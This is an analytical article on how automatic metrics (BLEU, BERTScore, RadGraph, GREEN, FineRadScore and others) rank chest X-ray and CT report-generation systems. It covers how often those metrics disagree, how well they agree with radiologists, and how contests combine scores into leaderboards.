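Some systems further down change rank much more from one metric to another. CheXpertPlus-MIMIC is fifth on 1/FineRadScore and 17th on 1/RadCliQ-v1, while VLCI-IU is 18th on the first and fifth on the second. GPT4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, is next to last on BLEU and tenth on GREEN. It had no special training on radiology reports, so it probably words its findings differently from the radiologists who wrote the references. LLM-CXR came last on all eight metrics.

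Of the 271 pairs of systems with different values of 1/FineRadScore, 66 (24%) are in the opposite order when ranked by 1/RadCliQ-v1. The share is 21% for GREEN and 1/FineRadScore, and 12% for BERTScore and 1/RadCliQ-v1. Two unrelated metrics would disagree on about half of the pairs, so these metrics have a good deal in common. But a team that finishes just ahead of another by one metric may well finish behind it by a different one.

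Many of the reversals involve very small gaps on FineRadScore. The top 20 systems score from 0.475 down to 0.446, which probably corresponds to average severity ratings of 2.11 to 2.24. MoERad-IU would then be about 0.03 of a grade behind the two leaders. Making the worst error one grade more severe in one of every 32 reports would produce the same gap. MoERad-IU's lead over MAIRA-2 on RadGraph, 0.247 to 0.187, is proportionally much larger.

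### Why the orders differ

The mix of patients partly explains this. Zhang and colleagues also scored normal and abnormal examinations separately. On the normal ones, MoERad-IU had the best BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph, 1/RadCliQ-v1 and RaTEScore of all 24 systems. On the abnormal ones, it ranked 13th by 1/FineRadScore, and its 1/RadCliQ-v1 was 0.755, compared with 2.061 on the normal ones. MedVersa had the best SembScore, RadGraph, 1/RadCliQ-v1 and 1/FineRadScore on the abnormal examinations.

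Reports on normal X-rays tend to repeat a few stock sentences, so a system that has learned those sentences matches the reference reports closely. MoERad-IU was trained on IU X-ray, which consists mostly of normal studies with short findings, as Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadMatch*. MoERad-IU's high overall scores therefore come in large part from patients with normal X-rays.

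Corbière and colleagues wrote one template containing only normal findings and used it as the report for every patient, regardless of the image. They compared it with ten chest X-ray systems on ReXrank's public test sets, using a language model to count the clinically significant errors in each report. On IU X-ray, the template had 0.38 such errors per report and the best system had 0.37. On MIMIC-CXR, which covers emergency patients and hospital inpatients with more to report, the template had 2.53 and the best system had 2.08.

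GREEN and FineRadScore both use a language model to score the same reports, so the patient mix cannot explain their disagreement. GREEN gives credit for matched findings, while ReXrank's FineRadScore reflects only the worst error. A report with nine matched findings and one emergency-level error gets 0.9 on GREEN and a severity rating of 4 on FineRadScore. A report with three matched findings and two significant errors one grade less severe gets 0.6 and 3, so GREEN ranks the first report higher and FineRadScore the second. Long reports that are mostly right but occasionally contain a dangerous mistake will tend to do better on GREEN than on FineRadScore.

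### First place on each test set

The other three test sets are public. They contain 2,347 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU X-ray and 62 from CheXpert Plus, a Stanford collection in which most of the reports set aside for testing had no Findings section. The system in first place was:

| Metric | ReXGradient | MIMIC-CXR | IU X-ray | CheXpert Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | MoERad-IU | Libra | MoERad-IU | RadPhi3.5Vision |
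| BERTScore | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | MedVersa | MAIRA-2 |
| SembScore | MedVersa | MedVersa | MoERad-IU | RadPhi3.5Vision |
| RadGraph | MoERad-IU | MedVersa | MoERad-IU | CXRMate-RRG24 |
| 1/RadCliQ-v1 | MoERad-IU | MedVersa | MoERad-IU | RadPhi3.5Vision |
| RaTEScore | MoERad-IU | MedVersa | MoERad-IU | CXRMate-RRG24 |
| GREEN | CXRMate | MedVersa | CXRMate | CXRMate-RRG24 |
| 1/FineRadScore | MedVersa and MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | CheXpertPlus-MIMIC | CXRMate-ED |

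On MIMIC-CXR, MedVersa ranks first on seven of the eight metrics, so the choice of metric hardly affects which system wins. On each of the other sets, at least four systems rank first on at least one metric. The CheXpert Plus rankings are the least reliable, because a few unusual reports among the 62 could change the winner.

The scores disagree most on IU X-ray, where CheXpertPlus-MIMIC ranks first on 1/FineRadScore, 11th on GREEN and 18th on 1/RadCliQ-v1. The two systems with the best GREEN scores, CXRMate (0.730) and VLCI-IU (0.698), rank 15th and 18th on 1/FineRadScore. A developer who tested only on this set could cite a clinical metric to justify choosing any one of several systems.

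### What the correlations show

Zhang and colleagues also calculated the Pearson correlation between each pair of metrics, which is 1 when two scores rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. On IU X-ray, the correlation with 1/RadCliQ-v1 was 0.90 for BERTScore and 0.84 for RadGraph. The correlation between GREEN and 1/FineRadScore was 0.59, and their correlations with the older metrics were mostly below 0.60. The pattern was similar on all four test sets.

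The figure of 0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERTScore is one of RadCliQ's four inputs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, give the relative weights as 0.370 for BERTScore, 0.253 for SembScore and 0.377 for RadGraph, leaving out BLEU. Suppose that these three scores were completely unrelated and all varied by the same amount. Their weighted sum would still correlate with BERTScore at

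0.370 ÷ √(0.370² + 0.253² + 0.377²) ≈ 0.63

In practice the inputs are related, because a report that follows its reference closely scores well on all of them, and this raises the correlation further.

The same overlap affects any count of wins. MoERad-IU was first on four metrics on ReXGradient, but 1/RadCliQ-v1 already contains BLEU and RadGraph, so three of those wins partly measure the same thing. Its first place on RaTEScore is stronger evidence, because RadCliQ does not use that metric. The correlation of 0.59 between GREEN and 1/FineRadScore is more informative than the 0.90, since neither metric is an input to the other. It shows that two measures designed to find clinical errors agree only moderately about how well systems avoid them. Whether either metric is accurate depends on how well it agrees with radiologists.

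### Entries that look like mistakes

Two entries in the published tables are probably errors, and either could mislead someone who re-sorts the tables. The first is MAIRA-2's GREEN score of 0.194 on IU X-ray, where 21 of the other 23 systems score above 0.47. MAIRA-2 ranks third on 1/FineRadScore and fifth on 1/RadCliQ-v1 for the same reports, and its GREEN scores on ReXGradient and CheXpert Plus are among the top five. A fault in one scoring run or a misprint is more likely than a real failure that shows up only in GREEN.

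On MIMIC-CXR, CXRMate and CXRMate-RRG24, the system that e-Health CSIRO built for RRG24, have identical scores to three decimal places on seven metrics and differ only on 1/FineRadScore (0.362 and 0.359). On ReXGradient they differ on every metric, with GREEN scores of 0.550 and 0.408. Two different models are unlikely to produce seven identical averages, so the organisers may have scored one set of reports twice or copied a row.

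If the same reports were scored twice, the 0.003 difference comes from FineRadScore's language-model judge, whose answers can vary between runs. That difference is enough to move a system from a tie for fourth place to a tie for eighth in that table.

### Newer systems

The leaderboard has changed since the challenge. When Liu and colleagues collected its results in February 2026, their own system, UniRG-CXR from Microsoft Research, led on 1/RadCliQ-v1 on all four test sets, for Findings alone and for Findings with Impression. On ReXGradient and IU X-ray, its score was more than 50% higher than the previous best. Because the score is a reciprocal, a 50% rise means the predicted number of errors fell by a third.

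UniRG-CXR ranks first on six of the seven metrics in the ReXrank documentation's example leaderboard of six systems from 2025, apparently for MIMIC-CXR. Its developers trained it directly to raise its scores on several of these metrics, so the agreement between them is less surprising than it would be for a system trained only to imitate reports.

Below first place the metrics still conflict:

| System | BLEU | BERTScore | SembScore | RadGraph | 1/RadCliQ-v1 | RaTEScore | GREEN |
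|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXOne-R1 | 0.218 | 0.461 | 0.455 | 0.235 | 1.060 | 0.519 | 0.314 |
| RadPhi4VisionCXR | 0.234 | 0.444 | 0.439 | 0.251 | 1.033 | 0.584 | 0.351 |

CheXOne-R1 ranks third and RadPhi4VisionCXR fourth, although CheXOne-R1 is behind on four of the metrics and has the lowest RaTEScore of all six systems. The weights from Liu and colleagues show roughly why. CheXOne-R1 leads by 0.017 on BERTScore (weight 0.370) and by 0.016 on SembScore (weight 0.253), for a weighted gain of 0.010. It trails by 0.016 on RadGraph (weight 0.377), for a weighted loss of 0.006. Including BLEU would reduce the difference a little. RaTEScore and GREEN do not affect the order.

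Changing only the training method can produce the same conflict. Liu and colleagues trained one version of their model to imitate radiologists' reports and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for reports that score well. On MIMIC-CXR, the reinforcement learning version scored higher on BERTScore (0.437 against 0.421) and SembScore (0.435 against 0.426) but lower on RadGraph (0.198 against 0.236). Liu and colleagues suggest that RadGraph is more sensitive to exact phrasing, which imitation teaches more directly. Training with both methods in turn gave the best result on all three metrics.

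### Disagreement without free text

Metrics can also conflict when every answer is yes or no. In the second task of CXR-LT 2026, systems had to recognise six findings for which they had received no labelled examples in training, such as goitre (an enlarged thyroid gland) and scoliosis (a sideways curve of the spine). Dong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge*, list seven submissions, which the table sorts by F1:

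| Team | F1 | Mean average precision | AUROC | Official place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laghaei, uccaeid and mshamani | 0.230 | 0.169 | 0.503 | 5= |
| Cool Peace | 0.203 | 0.311 | 0.671 | 2 |
| zuang | 0.174 | 0.224 | 0.590 | 3 |
| CVMAIL x MIHL | 0.118 | 0.432 | 0.807 | 1 |
| 2025110451 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.528 | 4 |

AUROC is the chance that a system gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen image with the finding than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The three teams in fifth place were therefore at chance level on this measure, yet their F1 was almost twice the winner's.

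The scores disagree because F1 depends on a threshold, while mean average precision and AUROC depend only on the order in which a system ranks the images. The organisers counted a finding as present if its probability was at least 0.5. Suppose a system gives 0.4 to every image that shows a goitre and 0.2 to every image that doesn't. Its average precision is 1 because the order is perfect, but its F1 is 0 because no image reaches the threshold. Something similar probably lowered the winner's F1. According to Dong and colleagues, the winning system measured how similar each image was to a written description of the finding, and there is no particular reason for those similarities to fall on the correct side of 0.5.

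Random guessing can earn a respectable F1. The organisers chose test images that each showed at least one of the six findings, so on average a finding was present in at least one image in six. At a rate of one in six, a program that tosses a coin for each answer would find half of the positive images (a recall of 1/2), and one in six of its yes answers would be right (a precision of 1/6), which gives an F1 of 0.25. Its average precision would be about 0.167, close to the 0.169 of the three teams. Those teams have identical scores on all three metrics, so they may have uploaded the same file.

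A team can largely fix a bad threshold by using the development data to choose a separate threshold for each finding. This changes F1 but not mean average precision, so mean average precision is the better guide here for comparing what systems can recognise. F1 still matters to a hospital that wants a program to raise alerts, because someone has to set the threshold first. Changing thresholds would not reconcile BLEU with FineRadScore, because they measure different properties of a report.

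In the contest's main task, on 30 findings with labelled training examples, the gap between the two kinds of metric was smaller, but they still gave different rankings. VIU was third on mean average precision, with 0.4599 against the winner's 0.5854, but had the best F1 of the ten leading teams, 0.4504 against 0.3518.

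## Which scores agree with radiologists

When GREEN and FineRadScore rank two systems in opposite orders, the scores alone aren't enough to tell which ranking to trust. Researchers therefore give radiologists a reference report and several candidate reports, and ask them to mark every error in each candidate. A good metric should give the higher score to the candidate with fewer errors.

Two figures summarise how often it does. One is the percentage of pairs in which the metric prefers the report with fewer errors, and tossing a coin would give 50%. The other is Kendall's tau, which in its basic form is

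tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Tau is 1 if the metric and the radiologists order every pair alike and 0 if their orders are unrelated. Without ties, a tau of 0.4 means that they agree on the order of 70% of the pairs. Some studies use Spearman's correlation instead, which also runs from −1 to 1 and compares the two rankings as a whole.

### ReXVal

Most tests of chest X-ray metrics use ReXVal, a 2023 dataset of 50 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, each with the radiologist's report and four candidate reports. Six radiologists counted the errors in all 200 candidates, using the same six error types as GREEN.

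The candidates are real reports on other patients, not AI-generated text. The dataset's creators picked them using four metrics, BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity (SembScore) and RadGraph. For each patient, they chose one report per metric that scored highly against the reference.

The first results were fairly good for all four metrics. Zhao and colleagues quote a tau of 0.515 for RadGraph, 0.511 for BERTScore, 0.499 for CheXbert and 0.462 for BLEU, and report 0.527 for their own metric, RaTEScore. On these figures, BLEU is only slightly worse than the metrics designed for medicine.

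But these calculations pool all 200 reports, and only 300 of the 19,900 possible pairs concern the same patient. The stock sentences of a normal report are easy to match and leave little room for error, while a long report on several diseases tends to have more errors and less overlap with any other text. A metric can therefore get a good tau by separating easy patients from hard ones. Schwartz and colleagues found that report length alone had a tau of 0.546 with the number of errors, higher than any of the figures above, although they counted only false findings and omissions.

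Every system in a challenge reports on the same patients, so a useful leaderboard metric must be able to pick the better of two reports on one X-ray. Schwartz and colleagues compared only such pairs, leaving out those that a metric scored equally. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each metric ordered as the radiologists did. An asterisk marks results that chance could explain.

| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both together | Tau, both together |
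|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 0.480 |
| GREEN | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 | 0.399 |
| RadRef | 69.8 | 70.2 | 73.1 | 0.353 |
| RadFact | 76.9 | 55.8* | 72.6 | 0.358 |
| F1-RadGraph | 67.2 | 49.7* | 65.3 | 0.284 |
| F1-CheXbert | 56.2* | 63.6 | 59.3 | 0.152 |
| BERTScore | 56.0* | 55.3* | 57.5 | 0.134 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1* | 51.9* | 50.2* | 0.004 |
| BLEU-4 | 42.2* | 49.1* | 45.1* | −0.093 |

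When Schwartz and colleagues pooled the patients again, BLEU-4 rose from 45.1% to 70.7%, and every other metric that uses a reference report gained at least 7 points. So BLEU's respectable early results came largely from differences between patients.

The order of the top four metrics is much less certain than the gap between them and the wording metrics. With only 50 patients, the 95% confidence interval for RadRef's 73.1% runs from 60.9% to 84.4%, and the test did not distinguish RadRef from CRIMSON, GREEN or RadFact when both error types were combined.

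The design of ReXVal also puts the metrics used to select its candidate reports at a disadvantage. The candidate chosen for its BLEU score will normally have the highest BLEU of the four, whatever the radiologists think of it, so the selection determines which report gets the higher BLEU score in three of the six pairs for each patient. Searching a large collection for the highest BLEU also tends to find reports that match the reference wording by luck. BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert and RadGraph may therefore agree better with radiologists on reports that weren't selected this way. GREEN, RadFact and CRIMSON were not used in the selection.

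### False findings and omissions

A metric can detect one kind of error well and another poorly. F1-RadGraph was better than chance on false findings but at chance on omissions, and F1-CheXbert showed the reverse. RadFact's weak result on omissions is surprising because its logical recall should fall when a report leaves something out. Schwartz and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4 and Llama 3 that its developers tested, which may partly explain the result.

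The second dataset that separates the two kinds of error is closer to a real leaderboard. For the RadEval software package, Xu and colleagues had radiologists mark the errors in reports that CheXagent, the CheXpert-Plus model and MAIRA-2 wrote on the same 208 examinations. In 148 cases the text was the Findings section, which ReXVal does not cover.

Agreement was lower than on ReXVal when Xu and colleagues compared the three reports on each patient. GREEN had a tau of 0.195 for clinically significant errors, about half its value on ReXVal and equivalent to putting about 60% of pairs in the right order. BERTScore had 0.160 and BLEU 0.153, with signs reversed here so that positive means agreement. BLEU's small positive result supports the suspicion that ReXVal understates BLEU's agreement with radiologists.

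F1-CheXbert was again good at detecting omissions, with a tau of 0.503 compared with 0.250 for GREEN, likely because leaving out a disease usually removes a label. No metric had a tau distinguishable from zero for false findings, wrong locations or wrong severities. A system that often reports an effusion on the wrong side might therefore lose little on any of these scores.

F1-CheXbert detects missing diseases well, but across the pooled set of 624 reports its tau was −0.074, which means that reports with higher scores tended to have a slightly larger number of significant errors.

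### How closely radiologists agree with each other

All these tests compare scores with radiologists' error counts, which also vary between readers. Schwartz and colleagues asked two radiologists to mark the errors in 100 generated reports, half from MAIRA-2 and half from LLaVA-Rad, and in the original hospital reports for the same X-rays. The radiologists checked each report against the image without knowing which reports were generated. The researchers then compared the two reports for each image to see which had more omissions. The tau between the two readers was 0.386.

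A single reader's error counts were also unreliable. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in the counts reflects real differences between reports, was 0.21 for one reader and 0.35 for the average of the two readers. Much of the variation in any one radiologist's counts therefore comes from chance and personal habit. This limits how closely any metric could match that radiologist and is a reason to prefer ReXVal's six readers to one or two.

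Agreement also depended on which radiologist the metrics were compared with. On omissions, most metrics ordered 60% to 64% of pairs of generated reports as the first reader did, but none did better than chance against the second. On false findings, CRIMSON agreed with the two readers on 75.8% and 76.0% of pairs, at least as often as the readers agreed with each other (71.0% or 57.5%, depending on which reader's ties the researchers left out). GREEN agreed with them on 51.6% and 58.7%, neither clearly better than chance. These comparisons are across different patients, so they may be distorted in the same way as the pooled ReXVal figures.

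The reference reports are another source of error. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, studied a method that gives the doctor a set of generated reports, large enough that at least one is acceptable with a chosen probability. The method needs an automatic test of acceptability, for which earlier work had used CheXbert labels. To check such tests, two radiologists assessed the original hospital report and ten reports generated by the model MedGemma for each of 97 patients.

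For each of 12 categories, such as pneumothorax (air around the lung) or foreign material, the radiologists noted whether the report was correct and whether the category mattered for this patient. A report was acceptable if it had no wrong or missing finding in a category that mattered. By this rule, 39.4% of the generated reports were acceptable, and 30 of the 97 original reports were not. Some of those 30 may contain real mistakes, while in others the radiologist on duty may have left out something already known from earlier images.

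Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared 14 versions of metrics with these judgements, after averaging the ten reports for each patient. Spearman's correlation was 0.700 for GREEN, 0.479 for RadCliQ-v1, 0.467 for BERTScore, 0.402 for RaTEScore, 0.372 for F1-RadGraph and 0.273 for BLEU. For F1 over the positive CheXbert labels it was −0.126, which chance could explain, so there was no sign that this metric could identify acceptable reports. When the researchers used CheXbert labels to calibrate one version of the method to a target of 70%, only 67% or 68% of its sets contained a report that the radiologists accepted. The other version reached 75% or 76%, but only by keeping more than nine of the ten reports per patient, so the selection would have helped the doctor very little.

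The result for GREEN is encouraging, but all the reports came from one model, so the correlation measures how well GREEN identifies the patients for whom that model writes good reports. It doesn't measure how well GREEN ranks two systems' reports on the same patient, and the correlation for that task was much lower in the RadEval data.

### Reports on CT scans

CT reports are longer and more detailed than chest X-ray reports, and the evidence on how well metrics score them is contradictory. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) generated chest CT reports with seven models and scored them with eight metrics. Clinical experts then rated the 25 reports from each model on which the metrics disagreed most, 175 in total. GREEN had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the expert ratings and F1-RadGraph 0.53, while the wording metrics ranged from 0.26 to 0.35. CRG, which was designed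 for CT, had a negative correlation.

The selection suits leaderboards because it shows which metric to trust when metrics conflict. It is less informative about typical reports, and extreme cases may have made the correlations look stronger or weaker than usual. CRG may also have done poorly partly because this comparison needed a separate score for each patient, whereas its designers calculate it over a whole test set.

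The second study gave the opposite result for GREEN. In *CT-FineBench*, Yuan, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two experts rate the factual accuracy of 100 chest CT reports by the model CT-CHAT and 100 abdominal reports by the model Merlin on a ten-point scale. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the average rating.

| Metric | Chest CT | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|
| CT-FineBench | 0.490 | 0.401 |
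| BLEU-2 | 0.479 | 0.114 |
| RaTEScore | 0.434 | 0.303 |
| BERTScore | 0.342 | 0.293 |
| F1-RadGraph | 0.171 | 0.341 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.158 | 0.097 |
| GREEN | 0.088 | 0.228 |

GREEN's correlations of 0.088 and, in CTest-Metric, 0.70 are both for chest CT reports from the same public collection, CT-RATE. A correlation from 100 reports has a margin of error of about ±0.2, so sampling alone can't explain the gap. The two studies chose their cases differently, and CTest-Metric mixed seven models of varying quality, which makes good and bad reports easier to tell apart. GREEN's usefulness for CT will remain uncertain until someone runs both designs on the same reports.

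CT-FineBench is a metric in which a language model turns each reference report into questions about details, such as "What is the diameter of the lung nodule in millimeters?", and looks for the answers in the generated report. A measurement within 10% of the reference gets full credit, one within 30% gets half, and a missing answer gets none. The questions all come from findings in the reference, so an invented tumour does not lower the score. Yuan and colleagues recommend combining CT-FineBench with a metric that measures precision.

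They also had a language model rewrite reference reports, both as correct paraphrases and as copies with small errors of detail. On chest CT, BLEU-2 gave the wrong copies 70.0 and the correct paraphrases 28.0. RaTEScore gave them nearly equal scores, 76.2 and 77.3. GREEN correctly scored the paraphrases higher, at 56.1 against 19.2 for the wrong copies. On abdominal CT, however, GREEN gave correct paraphrases only 17.6, while Merlin's actual reports scored 30.2. This supports the view of CRG's designers that GREEN generalises poorly to CT, at least for the abdomen.

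BLEU-2 failed the rewriting test on chest CT but came second in agreement with the experts, probably because all 100 reports came from CT-CHAT and had the same style. When the style is constant, a report that shares more words with the reference usually shares more of its findings too. This doesn't carry over to a leaderboard, where systems write in different styles.

### Developers who test their own metrics

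Many of these comparisons come from people who developed one of the metrics. In tests by their developers, RaTEScore led on ReXVal, CT-FineBench led on chest CT, and CRIMSON passed all 30 of its own test cases. Even in good faith, a team that believes severity matters will build a metric that weighs severity and a test on which such metrics score well.

Zhao and colleagues object that ReXVal gives the same error count to a one-sentence report and a twenty-sentence report with one mistake each. Their benchmark divides the number of errors in a sentence by the number that could have occurred. RaTEScore also led on this benchmark. They tuned its settings on 80% of the ratings and tested it on the rest.

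Baharoon and colleagues argue that radiologists don't weigh all errors equally. They built RadPref, a benchmark of 100 cases in which three chest radiologists rated two candidate reports from 1 ("completely wrong or clinically dangerous") to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). CRIMSON followed the radiologists' preferences more closely than the older metrics did. On ReXVal, though, CRIMSON and GREEN were about level in the developers' own analysis, with tau values of 0.61 to 0.71 and 0.62 to 0.70 respectively, depending on which metric had supplied the candidates. Simply counting the errors that GREEN finds gave 0.71 to 0.80, probably because the radiologists' scores on ReXVal are also error counts.

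Results are more convincing when they come from a rival or from someone without a metric to promote. Schwartz and colleagues found CRIMSON ahead of their own metric, RadRef, on ReXVal. GREEN has support from Kontogeorgis and colleagues and from CTest-Metric, neither of which had a metric to promote, but the CT-FineBench result goes against it. GREEN's lead in the RadEval data is weaker evidence, because two RadEval researchers also helped develop GREEN.

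### Scoring without a reference report

RadRef reached 73.1% on the same-image pairs in ReXVal, close to GREEN, without using the reference reports. A hospital could use such a score when no reference exists yet, for instance to monitor a system that drafts reports before a radiologist reads the image.

RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs. If each tie counts as half a correct answer, its agreement with radiologists falls to 64.3%. CRIMSON's agreement is 8.3 points higher by that measure, but with 50 patients, the gap could be due to chance.

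When Schwartz and colleagues changed only the model that reads the X-ray, the agreement varied widely:

| Image model | Agreement with radiologists on ReXVal |
|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 73.1% |
| Lingshu-32B | 68.6% |
| RadVLM-7B | 60.0% |
| MedGemma-4B | 43.3% |

The smallest MedGemma model often identified findings that were marked absent in the reference report, and so gave higher scores to reports that wrongly included them. Organisers who use this kind of score would therefore have to use the same image model for every submission and name it publicly.

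To check that RadRef uses the image, Schwartz and colleagues scored reports against other patients' X-rays, and the metric's agreement with radiologists fell by much more than chance would explain. But 23.4% of radiologists' own reports scored below zero, the score of a report that mentions nothing. In comparisons with LLaVA-Rad's reports, RadRef scored the radiologist's report higher in 64.1% of cases, while choosing whichever report listed more findings picked the radiologist's in 62.2%. Some of RadRef's apparent ability to tell better reports from worse ones may therefore come from how much a report says. All the tests used MIMIC-CXR, and the image models may have seen some of its X-rays in training.

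### From pairs of reports to whole systems

A metric that picks the better report only slightly more often than a coin toss seems useless for ranking. A leaderboard, however, compares averages over many cases, and averaging removes errors that are independent of each other. For each test case, take the metric's score for system A minus its score for system B, and write it as

difference = d + b + random error

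Here d is the amount by which A is truly better on average, and b is any bias of the metric towards A, or against A if b is negative. The random error has an average of zero and a standard deviation s. It covers both the metric's unpredictable mistakes and the ordinary variation from patient to patient. If these errors are independent, their average over n cases has a standard deviation of s/√n. The chance that the leaderboard puts A above B is then approximately

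Φ((d + b) × √n ÷ s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose that A is better by a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.1s). The table shows how often A comes out ahead without bias, and with a bias of 0.15s against it.

| Test cases | No bias | Bias against A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 48% |
| 100 | 84% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 6% |
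| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

An unbiased metric that picks the better of two systems on 54% of single cases will almost always rank them correctly over 1,000 cases. If bias makes the metric favor the worse system, adding cases makes the wrong ranking more certain.

A metric's preference for a certain writing style is this kind of bias, because a system writes in much the same style for every patient. If a metric rewards the phrase "no acute cardiopulmonary process" over an equally correct alternative, a system that always uses the phrase gains on every normal X-ray. Style affects some systems' scores more than others, so it can change their order. When Sharma and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase the reports of their seven models without changing the medical content, F1-RadGraph fell by 42% for one model and rose by 69% for another. The style of the reference reports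 can cause the same problem, and Jeong and colleagues changed the order of the systems by condensing the normal findings in those reports.

BERTScore has a simpler bias, toward reports with no findings. For 150 patients, Schwartz and colleagues scored both MAIRA-2's report and a report with no findings against the reference report. The empty report scored higher in 90.7% of cases by BERTScore and 10.7% by GREEN, with ties counted as half. On a larger test set, BERTScore would probably still rank a system that reports nothing above MAIRA-2. The empty report also scored higher in 54.7% of cases by CRIMSON, but this result is harder to judge because some of MAIRA-2's reports may deserve a negative score.

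High agreement on single reports is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct leaderboard, and the tests above measure only agreement on reports. To check the order of systems, radiologists would have to judge reports from many systems on the same patients, and researchers could then compare the radiologists' ranking with the scores' ranking. ReXVal can't be used for this because no system wrote its candidate reports. The RadEval data come closer, with three systems on the same 208 examinations, but that gives only three pairs of systems to check.

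## How several scores become one ranking

Averaging over many test cases reduces a metric's random errors but leaves its biases, so contest organisers tend to compute several metrics with different biases. They then need a rule to turn the scores into one ranking. They can rank by one primary metric, by the plain mean of several, by a weighted mean, or by the mean of each team's ranks. They can also ask clinicians to judge the best entries. The same scores can produce different winners depending on the rule.

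### One primary metric

ReXrank ranks systems by a single metric and publishes the others for information. ImageCLEF's caption contest did the same through 2024, with BLEU-1 as its primary metric up to 2022 and BERTScore in 2023 and 2024.

The switch changed what teams built. *Overview of ImageCLEFmedical 2024* (Rückert, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2024) reports that some teams in 2023 were still tuning their systems mainly for BLEU-1 and scored very well on some metrics and very badly on others. In 2024 the scores were much more even, and the winner did well on nearly every metric.

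Under this rule, the order of two systems depends only on their own scores on one metric, so a third entrant cannot affect it. But the ranking then depends entirely on which metric is chosen. In 2024 the organisers computed ten metrics for the best run of each of 11 teams. PCLmed won with a BERTScore of 0.630 and was also first on six of the other nine metrics. On ClinicalBLEURT, a version of BLEURT trained further on doctors' notes, PCLmed was seventh. DS@BioMed was first and KDE-medical-caption second, although they were ninth and last on BERTScore. Spearman's correlation between the BERTScore and ClinicalBLEURT rankings is −0.45, so teams that ranked high on one tended to rank low on the other.

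ClinicalBLEURT is probably the metric at fault. DS@BioMed had a BLEU-1 of 0.012, so its captions were very short, shared hardly any words with the references, or both. Yet Rückert and colleagues had added ClinicalBLEURT and another medical metric that year, thinking that one of the new metrics might become the primary one. They also wrote that caption evaluation should not rest on a single metric, and in 2025 ImageCLEF began averaging six.

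### The plain mean

In RRG24, Xu and colleagues gave five metrics equal weight. The table shows the full results for the Findings section. The last column gives the mean of each team's five ranks and is not part of the official results.

| Team | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | F1-CheXbert | F1-RadGraph | Overall | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-Health CSIRO | 11.68 | 26.16 | 53.80 | 57.49 | 28.67 | 35.56 | 1.6 |
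| MAIRA | 11.24 | 26.58 | 54.22 | 57.87 | 25.48 | 35.08 | 1.4 |
| AIRI | 9.97 | 25.82 | 52.42 | 54.25 | 25.29 | 33.55 | 3.2 |
| Gla-AI4BioMed | 7.65 | 24.35 | 52.69 | 46.21 | 24.13 | 31.01 | 4.4 |
| SICAR | 6.62 | 23.66 | 50.74 | 49.00 | 24.62 | 30.93 | 5.2 |
| CID | 7.46 | 23.30 | 50.89 | 50.47 | 21.45 | 30.71 | 5.2 |
| iHealth-Chile-3&2 | 4.81 | 15.96 | 44.03 | 33.69 | 18.41 | 23.38 | 7.8 |
| iHealth-Chile-1 | 6.46 | 20.51 | 49.23 | 9.35 | 18.59 | 20.83 | 7.2 |

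MAIRA led e-Health CSIRO by small margins on three metrics, for a total of 1.22 points. e-Health CSIRO led by 0.44 on BLEU-4 and by 3.19 on F1-RadGraph, which it had used as a reward in training. This gave e-Health CSIRO a net lead of 2.41 points across the five metrics, and dividing by five gives the winning margin of 0.48.

Including F1-RadGraph decided first place. Without it, MAIRA would have beaten e-Health CSIRO by 37.48 to 37.28. If the other four metrics shared the remaining weight equally, e-Health CSIRO would win whenever F1-RadGraph counted for more than about 6% of the total, so the metric's exact weight hardly matters.

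On the Impression section, e-Health CSIRO won more clearly. It scored 35.28 against MAIRA's 34.06, led on three of the five metrics, and would still have won without F1-RadGraph. MAIRA would have come first only if the organisers had ranked by ROUGE-L or BERTScore alone.

When metrics are weighted equally, those on which teams' scores differ most have the most influence on the ranking. In the Findings table, F1-CheXbert scores run from 9.35 to 57.87, a range of almost 49 points. The range is 7 points for BLEU-4 and between 10 and 11 for each of the other three metrics.

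At the bottom of the table, iHealth-Chile-1 beat iHealth-Chile-3&2 on four of the five metrics but still came last, because it trailed by 24 points on F1-CheXbert. That may be the right outcome, since an F1-CheXbert of 9.35 suggests that its reports rarely named the correct diseases. But the size of that one gap determined the order, even though the organisers had not given F1-CheXbert a larger weight. Similarly, higher up in the Impression table, SICAR finished fourth and Gla-AI4BioMed fifth, although SICAR scored higher only on F1-CheXbert.

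### A mean of means: ImageCLEF since 2025

Damm and colleagues describe ImageCLEF's ranking score for 2025 as an average of six metrics, but the published numbers come from two steps. The organisers first average four "relevance" metrics (image-caption similarity, BERTScore, ROUGE-1 and BLEURT) and, separately, two "factuality" metrics (UMLS concept F1 and AlignScore). The overall score is the mean of the two averages:

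overall = ½ × (sum of the four relevance metrics ÷ 4) + ½ × (sum of the two factuality metrics ÷ 2)

Because the metrics are grouped, each relevance metric has a weight of 1/8 and each factuality metric a weight of 1/4. A plain mean of all six metrics would have swapped fifth and sixth place in 2025, putting JJ-VMed (0.367) ahead of the AUEB NLP Group (0.363).

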